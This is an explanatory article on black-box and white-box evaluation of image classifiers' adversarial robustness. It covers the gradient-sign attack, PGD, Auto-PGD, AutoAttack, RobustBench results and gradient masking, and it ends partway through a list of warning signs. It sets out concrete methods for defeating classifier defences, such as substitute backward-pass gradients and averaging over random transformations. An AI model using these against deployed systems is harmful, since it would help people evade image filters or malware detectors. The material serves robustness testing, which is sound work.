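# Black-box and white-box evaluation of classifier robustness, and what each shows about why a model fails

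## Classifiers, adversarial examples and levels of access

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct when someone changes the input slightly. In a black-box evaluation, evaluators use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. In a white-box evaluation, they also use its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), gradients and activations (the values that the network's internal units take on a given input). The two approaches can give different results for the same model, and they support different claims about why it fails. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, so the definitions below use images.

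### From an image to a label

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, which researchers usually scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three values per pixel. CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, so each of its images is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

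Suppose a four-pixel image of a cat has the values 0.55, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.50, and a classifier adds the first and third pixels to get its "cat" logit and the second and fourth to get its "dog" logit. The logits are 1.10 and 1.00, so the classifier labels the image "cat" with a probability of about 52%. The loss measures how wrong this output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and its value for this image is about 0.64. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

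The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows how to do that. It is a list of slopes, one per pixel, here negative for the first and third pixels and positive for the other two. Darkening the first and third pixels by 0.03 and brightening the others by 0.03 gives logits of 1.04 and 1.06, which changes the label to "dog". The image has crossed the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. For this classifier, the boundary is the set of images whose two sums are equal.

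The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value, here 0.03. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here 0.06. An attacker could also have flipped the label by darkening only the first pixel by 0.12, which gives a distance of 0.12 on both measures. Spreading faint changes over the whole picture instead of concentrating them in one pixel therefore reduces the L-infinity distance more than the L2 distance.

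Such changes have a much larger effect on real images, which have many more input values. Shifting every pixel by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, moves the gap between the two logits above by only 0.016. With 3,072 values and weights of the same size, it would move the gap by 12. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that for linear scores in general, the shift grows with the number of inputs while the L-infinity distance stays the same.

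### Adversarial examples and threat models

Two groups reported in 2013 that deliberate changes of this kind defeat trained classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, used gradients to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with images and coined the term "adversarial examples". On handwritten digits, they found changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel that cut a network's accuracy to 0%. The direction of the change mattered much more than its size, since random noise more than ten times as strong, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% accuracy.

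An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong even though its true class is the same. Most studies of attacks assume without checking that the true class stays the same, which holds only for small changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an L-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into a plain grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. Testers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the test allows under a stated distance measure. Common L-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

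The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Some attackers want any wrong label and others want a particular one. A malware author may not need to keep changes small, so long as the program still does its damage. The threat model also determines which attacks refute a claim of robustness. If a classifier's designers claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 but exceeds that L2 limit is worth knowing about but does not contradict their claim. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend these budgets because they are precise and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

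### Robust accuracy, and why a failed attack proves little

Let d(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a model misclassify the image x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already gets x wrong. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images with d(x) > ε. At ε = 0, it is the ordinary, or clean, accuracy.

Computing d(x) exactly is usually infeasible for a large network. An attack finds a change that causes an error, and that change is at least as large as d(x), the smallest such change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value. An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists or because the search was poor. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an experiment can only try some attacks. Random testing is even weaker. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs,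 a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, shows how much a single attack can overstate robustness. One of the CIFAR-10 models it tests adds random noise inside the network and averages its predictions. At a budget of 8/255, this model kept 79.7% accuracy against an attack that estimated gradients from its scores, 48.6% against another attack on the scores, and 23.5% against one that followed the model's own gradients, averaged over the noise. An evaluator who stopped after the first attack would have reported more than three times the accuracy that remained under the third. The model's true robustness may be lower still, since 23.5% is only the lowest figure among the attacks tried.

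Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measure the computation an attack uses in queries, meaning passes through the model, and point out that using more queries can only make a model look weaker. A tester can therefore reject a new model without further attacks if it already does worse after an attack with few queries than an established model does after one with many.

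The standard way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits and cut the error on a one-step gradient attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the model remained very confident in its remaining mistakes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave the method its usual form as two nested problems. The inner problem searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to lower the loss on whatever the search finds. The paper used projected gradient descent for the inner search, which takes many small steps along the gradient. The method has improved a great deal since then, but it lowers accuracy on unchanged images. According to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*,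 the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the public ranking RobustBench reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% on unchanged images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

### Robustness curves

A single figure such as 75.28% belongs to one budget, and the ranking of models can change with the budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks that differed in how their developers had trained them. Converted from error rates to robust accuracy, some of their L-infinity results are:

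| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training with a "robust loss" | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training is more accurate at the smallest perturbation budget, but it no longer leads at 4/255, and the robust-loss model is more than three times as accurate at 8/255. Each column is a fair test, but reporting only one could make either method look better, depending on which column was chosen.

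A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against every budget in a range, so the tester doesn't have to choose one. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change give the whole curve from one run, since the tester only has to sort the images by the distance found. Attacks that look for the strongest adversarial example within a fixed budget give one point per run. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review, recommends the first kind for studying how sensitive a model is and the second for judging its security. With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed on every image, so a curve that never reaches zero points to a faulty attack.

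Crossings also occur in larger networks. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two. Rankings also changed with the distance used. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under L-infinity fell into the bottom half under each of the other distances they tried. However, under L-infinity they found just one pair of models whose order reversed only at budgets above the usual one, so the usual budget is less arbitrary there than the changes in rank suggest.

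### What each level of access allows

Black-box and white-box access are the ends of a scale. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks and sorts them by what the attacker needs, starting from access to the predicted label alone, as with a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "no match". With labels alone, an evaluator can measure accuracy on any images, including altered ones, and can also find points on the decision boundary. The evaluator takes a picture labelled "cat" and one labelled "dog", blends them half and half, reads the label, and keeps halving the stretch in which the label switches. Ten halvings locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. This gives an upper limit on d(x), the distance from the original picture x to the nearest point on the decision boundary. The limit is usually loose,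 but further queries can tighten it.

Many services return scores as well, either for every class or for the few most likely ones. With all the scores, an evaluator can compute the loss and see it change before the label does. Changing one input value slightly and computing the loss again gives an estimate of one entry in the gradient, so estimating the full gradient this way for one CIFAR-10 image takes about three thousand queries. Attacks have not always made good use of the extra information that scores provide. Suya and colleagues built an attack that uses the score of the top class, but an existing attack that uses only the label mostly outperformed it.

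An evaluator may also have a surrogate model, or training data from which to build one. The evaluator can compute anything on the surrogate and then try the resulting adversarial examples on the tested model. This needs no earlier queries to the tested model, which matters for an attacker such as a malware author who cannot reach the victim's scanner. Suya and colleagues treat data and queries as separate resources, which seems right because an evaluator with a surrogate may also see the tested model's labels, its scores or neither. How much the evaluator can learn from a surrogate attack depends on how closely the two models' decision boundaries agree.

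With gradient access, an attacker can compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it. One forward pass, which computes the network's output, and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for all 3,072 input values. Attacks then need much less computation and are usually stronger, except where gradient masking has made the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

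With full access to weights and activations, an evaluator can read the network's internal values for an image, which queries do not return directly. The evaluator can also switch off part of the network and run the image again, or write an adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence in use. Knowing the weights also makes it possible to seek certificates, which are proofs that no change within the budget alters the prediction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds fine-tuning, which means training the model further to see how it responds. White-box access typically leaves out the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes, so someone with all the weights may still lack data that someone building a surrogate model has.

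Anyone with white-box access can also run every black-box attack, so a white-box evaluation should find at least as many failures as a black-box one. If a black-box attack succeeds on images where a gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is probably faulty.

### Whether a model fails, how easily, and why

Whether a model fails, how small a change is enough to make it fail, and what inside it produces the failure are three separate questions that are easy to confuse. One misclassified image shows that the model fails, and an evaluator can find one with access only to the model's predicted labels. The smallest sufficient change is harder to determine because an attack gives only an upper bound on it. To show that no smaller change would work, the evaluator needs a proof.

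Explaining why a classifier fails takes different evidence from showing that it fails, as the first papers on adversarial examples illustrate. Szegedy and colleagues described these examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Both accounts are consistent with tiny changes fooling the models. Goodfellow and colleagues also derived a one-step attack from the linear account, and it worked on a wide variety of models. This is good evidence that, near many images, the loss is close enough to linear for a single step to succeed. It does not establish that linearity is the main cause, since an attack can work for reasons other than the ones that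 suggested it.

The weights of the four-pixel classifier are its whole mechanism, so an evaluator can read the cause of a failure directly from them. In a deep network, the gradient shows which pixels matter near a particular image, but it does not identify the internal units or directions responsible for the failure. To find those, an evaluator has to propose a part of the network as the cause, change it, and see whether the failure disappears.

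## Attacks that follow the model's gradient

The gradient of the loss gives one slope per input value, and the simplest attack uses those slopes once. The attacker raises every value that has a positive slope by the full perturbation budget ε and lowers every value that has a negative slope by the same amount:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its true class, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. The change of 0.03 per pixel that switched the four-pixel image's classification from cat to dog used this method.

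Under an L-infinity limit, each input value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The attacker therefore moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, whatever the size of its slope. If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the limit would raise it more. Under an L2 limit, all the values share a single limit on total change, so the attacker moves each one in proportion to its slope.

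Because logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the pixels into a probability, the sign attack finds the worst possible change exactly, rather than approximating it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than those used for photographs, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

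### The linear explanation

Suppose a linear score has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight has size 0.01. Each input can change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every input changes by the full amount in the direction that raises the score, each adds about 0.00031, for a total shift of about 0.96. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is 0.00031 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. The two changes are the same size under both the L-infinity and L2 distances and differ only in direction.

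The advantage of the gradient's signs over random signs is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the image. For ImageNet images in the common format of 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, it is about 388.

This is why random testing misses adversarial examples. If the correct class leads by 0.1, an attacker can close the gap by changing each pixel by less than 1/255. A tester who changes each pixel by the full 8/255 in a random direction would need to shift that lead by almost six times the typical amount, which happens about once in 200 million tries. Training on random noise fails for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues added a random +ε or −ε to each pixel during training, the network still misclassified 86.2% of sign-attack images, hardly fewer than after ordinary training.

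Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this arithmetic, which in general gives a shift of ε·m·n for n inputs with weights of average size m. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose nearly linear components because they make training easier. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed an alternative.

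A shift of 0.96 matters only relative to the correct class's lead, and that lead is also a sum over 3,072 inputs, so it may grow with the size of the image too. The calculation explains why the gradient's direction is so much more effective than a random one, but not why the leads in trained networks are small enough for the attack to overcome.

Researchers have also disputed how linear real networks are. Many networks divide the input space into regions, and their output is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its sign-attack version lie in different regions, and that a line in the attack's direction crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The finding rules out exact linearity, but a line can cross many regions while the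 slope hardly changes.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, argue that this weaker kind of linearity holds over the typical distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They proved that in certain two-layer networks, trained on data that fills only some of the input dimensions, the gradient changes little over that distance in the unused directions. In their experiments on full-size models, a linear approximation predicted the output well after both random and adversarial steps. They accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale, since multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones.

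### Projected gradient descent

A one-step attack follows the gradient measured at its starting point, so it can end in the wrong place if the gradient changes along the way. A model trained only against such attacks can therefore remain vulnerable to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% accuracy on unchanged images and 0.00% against a stronger set of attacks. The same training method at 4/255 gave 61.58% accuracy against the stronger attacks.

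Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures the gradient again after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest one that the budget allows. For the L-infinity distance, projection just clips each value. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting image within the budget around the original.
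2. Compute the gradient there and move every value by α in the direction of its slope.
3. Clip every value to within ε of the original, and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from another random image, and count the attack as a success if any run changes the label.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. The pixel can take any value from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and its slope stays positive, it moves to 107, then to 109, which projection cuts back to 108. If the slope later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back to 106. The one-step attack would have left it at 108.

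Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used typical settings of 20 steps of size ε/4 with three random restarts, and recorded each step on 3,000 images per model. The average loss and the steadiness of the gradient's direction looked similar in adversarially trained models whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the first wrong label distinguished these models better. The evidence comes from one small network design and one dataset of clothing images, but it is a reason not to infer robustness from the shape of an attack's path.

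Restarts matter because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested the effect of the starting point by running PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although the end points were far apart and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image. The paper conjectured that no attack using only the loss gradients would be much stronger than PGD, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

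The conjecture held up fairly well for the paper's own CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy later fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under stronger attacks. It held up badly for many other defences, because PGD's result depends on the step size and on the loss the attacker tries to raise.

### Auto-PGD and the step size

Large steps explore the permitted images quickly but overshoot peaks in the loss, while small steps may never reach a good peak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjusts its own step size, so the user sets only the number of steps.

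Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the range that each value may cover. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

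The checks at steps 22 and 41 are 19 steps apart, so the first condition holds if 14 or fewer of those steps raised the loss. After halving the step size, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, which keeps the very large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single fixed-step version. Changing the loss made a larger difference, as the same fixed-step version lowered robust accuracy to 50.42% when it increased the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

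### Three losses

An attack that follows the gradient needs a loss to increase. Increasing cross-entropy, the obvious choice because training uses it, does not always bring an image closer to a wrong label. The table gives the three losses that Croce and Hein compared, where z is the vector of logits and zᵧ is the logit of the true class. It shows their values for an image with a logit of 5 for the true class and 4 and 1 for the other two. The last column shows the values after all three logits are multiplied by 10, which does not change the prediction.

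| Loss | Formula | Logits 5, 4, 1 | Logits 50, 40, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −zᵧ + log(sum of exp(z) over all classes) | 0.33 | 0.00005 |
| Logit margin | (highest wrong logit) − zᵧ | −1 | −10 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | logit margin ÷ (highest logit − third-highest logit) | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Scaling up the logits pushes the cross-entropy and its gradient almost to zero. If the logits are large enough, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow, although the decision boundary has not moved.

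The logit margin measures the model's decision directly, because it is positive exactly when a wrong class has overtaken the true one, but its size depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, which does not change when a constant is added to all the logits or when they are all multiplied by a positive constant. Its denominator also steers the search towards images on which the top two classes are close and the third is well behind. Attacks using the logit margin were weaker on some models, leaving robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than attacks using this ratio, and they never beat the ratio by more than 5 points.

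Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed the loss again in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. They subtract the probability of the true class from the highest probability among the wrong classes, instead of subtracting logits. Each probability depends on every logit, so all the classes affect the result. On 29 of the leading robust models, they found this attack stronger than the existing single attacks. No loss is best on every model, which is one reason to combine several attacks.

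### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is the combination that Croce and Hein built. It has no settings to adjust and runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps, towards any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the difference-of-logits ratio, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss within the budget, again towards nine classes.
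- Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and makes random changes for up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The combination is useful because attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, and because a defence that stops one attack may not stop another. Some of the results that Croce and Hein published for CIFAR-10 models at a budget of about 8/255 show both effects. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent:

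| Defence | Reported by its developers | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| A replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 55.0 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 44.06 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Layers that keep only their largest activations | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

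The three gradient attacks gave nearly the same results on the adversarially trained model. On the model in the last row, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack that uses no gradients found the most.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models with no random component, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from an attack with 180 restarts that needed far more computation. AutoAttack also gave lower figures in all nine evaluations of models with a random component. Most of the developers had run PGD or something weaker and had taken its failure as evidence of robustness. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for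 new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench in 2026

RobustBench, which publishes rankings of classifier robustness, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. Bunzel lists the leading model on each of RobustBench's four rankings as of July 2026.

| Ranking | Budget | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% |
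| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

In late 2020, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking had 65.87% accuracy under attack. A model with ordinary training had 94.78% accuracy on unchanged images and 0.00% under attack. All four leaders in 2026 use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which inserts an operation before each activation function in an adversarially trained network. The operation flattens small variations around a channel's average value, so that a slight change in the input has less effect. The newest model in the rankings dates from 2024, so the table may understate what is now possible.

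### Criticism of AutoAttack as a standard

One criticism of AutoAttack is that it misses some adversarial examples because it targets only nine of ImageNet's thousand classes. Melamed and colleagues show images on which AutoAttack failed but an attack aimed at the class with the 18th or 52nd highest logit succeeded. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the easiest to reach, because the gap to another class may close faster. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 1 below the true class's and the gap closes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of distance, while the logit for "truck" is 3 below and the gap closes at a rate of 3. A linear estimate puts the boundary with "dog" at a distance of 2 and the boundary with "truck" at 1. Melamed and colleagues ranked the classes by this estimate and ran Auto-PGD on the nine with the closest estimated boundaries. Their attack succeeded on every image where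 AutoAttack had succeeded and on several more.

Their attack also needs only about 1,900 passes through the model per image, against 9,727 for AutoAttack. AutoAttack is often criticised for the computation it needs, much of which comes from parts that add little. In *Less Is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched off parts of AutoAttack one by one on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On one robust model under the L-infinity limit, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of images, and the targeted version raised this to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack then added no successes but raised the average number of passes from 1,440 to 6,683. The evaluation in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB for this reason. Square Attack is harder to leave out, because it raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5% on another model, whose defence relies on misleading gradients.

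*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats an earlier criticism that AutoAttack alters images so much that a detector can easily spot them, and that its results depend on image resolution. Detection matters when evaluating a whole system that has a detector in front of the classifier, but much less when measuring how far an image is from the classifier's decision boundary.

A more serious problem is the budget, which every attack on the benchmark shares. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 model with 73.71% robust accuracy, and reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that the model got wrong. The attack damaged the evidence for the true class in those images, so they are not adversarial examples. Part of the remaining gap to 100% on the CIFAR-10 ranking is therefore probably not caused by flaws in the models,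 and 100% is not a sensible target.

When the standard test is fixed, developers are also more likely to build defences that happen to stop it. *RobustBench* restricts which kinds of model it accepts and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack warns that it may have overestimated robustness.

### What a successful attack reveals

A successful gradient attack puts an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary. The difference between the original image and the altered one also gives a direction in which the model is sensitive. There are other such directions, since PGD reaches different peaks from different starting points. The direction may also be hard to interpret. For the logistic regression on 3s and 7s, the most damaging change is the sign of each weight, yet Goodfellow and colleagues note that a person would not readily connect the resulting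 pattern with the difference between the two digits.

The gradient cannot identify which units or features cause that sensitivity, because it adds up the effects of every path through the network, and very different networks can have the same total. For example, the four-pixel classifier could have one internal unit that computes the whole difference between the "cat" and "dog" sums, or four units that each pass on one pixel. The two networks give the same logits for every image, so they have the same gradients and adversarial examples, and no attack on their inputs can distinguish them. Switching off one unit would distinguish them, because it would remove all the evidence from the first network but only a quarter of it from the second. In larger networks the same difficulty applies to features, which may share units through superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

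## Gradients that mislead, and how black-box attacks expose them

A gradient attack can fail on a model that has many adversarial examples, because the gradient may not give a useful direction for finding them. This is called gradient masking. The decision boundary stays roughly where it was, but the gradient no longer helps an attack reach it. A developer who tests such a model with projected gradient descent (PGD) may mistake its high robust accuracy for real robustness.

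Gradient masking can arise unintentionally during training. Carlini and colleagues note that a weak form of adversarial training can teach a network to have gradients that point in useless directions near each image, which defeats the one-step attack. In other models, the design guarantees masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls masking by design "obfuscated gradients" and identifies three forms: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

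### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when the model contains an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or when numerical errors corrupt the calculation. *MoCo-EA* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 model that rounds every input value to the nearest fifth before classifying the image.

Suppose the four-pixel classifier had the same rounding step, and a cat image had the values 0.54, 0.48, 0.54 and 0.48. These round to 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, so the logits are 1.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog". A tiny change to any pixel, such as raising the second to 0.481, leaves its rounded value the same, so all four slopes are zero and PGD never changes the image. But changing each pixel by 0.05 can produce an adversarial example with the values 0.49, 0.53, 0.49 and 0.53, which round to 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 and change the label to "dog".

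Athalye and colleagues' remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real model forwards, so the label and the loss are correct, but computes the gradient on the backward pass with a smooth operation that approximates the awkward one. Rounding changes its input only a little, so it can be replaced by the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The slopes are then those of the classifier without rounding, negative for the first and third pixels and positive for the others, and following them leads directly to the adversarial example above.

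The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Even when used only on the backward pass, the stand-in gives a slightly inaccurate gradient, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

The stand-in can be more complex than the identity function. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. Under the developers' own attack, the encoded model had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The new attack reduced this to 0%.

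### Stochastic gradients

Some defences make a random choice every time they run, so a single gradient describes only one of the many models the attacker may face. One defence for ImageNet resized each 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. When its developers attacked a small, fixed set of these combinations, accuracy fell to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible".

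The remedy is expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker draws several random versions of the defence, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. This works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output. With this attack, Athalye and colleagues cut the accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Against another defence, which switches off randomly chosen activations, ten draws per step were enough.

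For randomised models, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choice and attacking again. If the attack still fails, the randomness was not the cause, and the attack itself probably has a fault.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Other defences run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation passes through every repetition and multiplies the gradient by a new factor each time. Over a hundred repetitions, a typical factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient about 38,000-fold, while a typical factor of 1.1 enlarges it about 14,000-fold.

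Purification defences often replace the input with a similar generated image and classify that. Defense-GAN, for example, has a generative network that produces images of handwritten digits. It searches for the network's output closest to the input and classifies that output.

Here the attacker can use a change of variables. The image is written as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function whose outputs the purifier g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). The defended model then computes f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. This contains no loop, so the attacker can adjust z with ordinary gradients. For Defense-GAN, h is the generative network itself. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among its outputs. A perfect purifier would leave these unchanged, but the real one searches imperfectly and altered them. A second attack, which used a differentiable stand-in for the purifier, succeeded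 on 45% of images.

### Multiplying the logits by 100

Masking does not need an unusual design. Suppose a two-class model gives an image the logits 2 for the true class and 0 for the other. The true class has a probability p of about 0.88, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p − 1)·∇z₁ + (1 − p)·∇z₂

where z₁ is the logit of the true class and z₂ is the other logit. The two coefficients are −0.12 and 0.12, so the attack lowers the first logit and raises the second.

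Multiplying all the model's logits by 100 changes no decision. The logits here become 200 and 0, and the probability of the wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Most networks run in single precision, a number format whose smallest positive value is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores the wrong class's probability as 0 and the true class's as 1, and both coefficients become exactly zero. In exact arithmetic the scaling would not affect a sign attack, which ignores the size of each slope, but in single precision every slope is now zero, so the attack has no sign to use.

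Croce and Hein showed the effect in a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 on 1,000 images, first on the original model and then with its logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits made the attack effective.

Their other results for the same model show how large the error was. The model classified 81.30% of unchanged images correctly, and its accuracy was still 79.67% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which would suggest the model was almost fully robust. Accuracy fell to 47.99% under Square Attack, which sees only scores, and to 40.22% under all four parts of AutoAttack together. The developers had reported 43.17%, so the masking had not misled them, though it would have misled anyone who relied on a standard attack.

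*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same fault in models that process voting ballots. After training, the models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, and their gradients vanished. A modified form of Croce and Hein's scale-free loss, the difference-of-logits ratio, solved the problem. The modification was needed because the standard form uses the third-highest logit, which a two-class model does not have.

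### Five warning signs

A developer can often detect masking without knowing its cause, by comparing the results of several attacks. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** The many-step attack can make the same move and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
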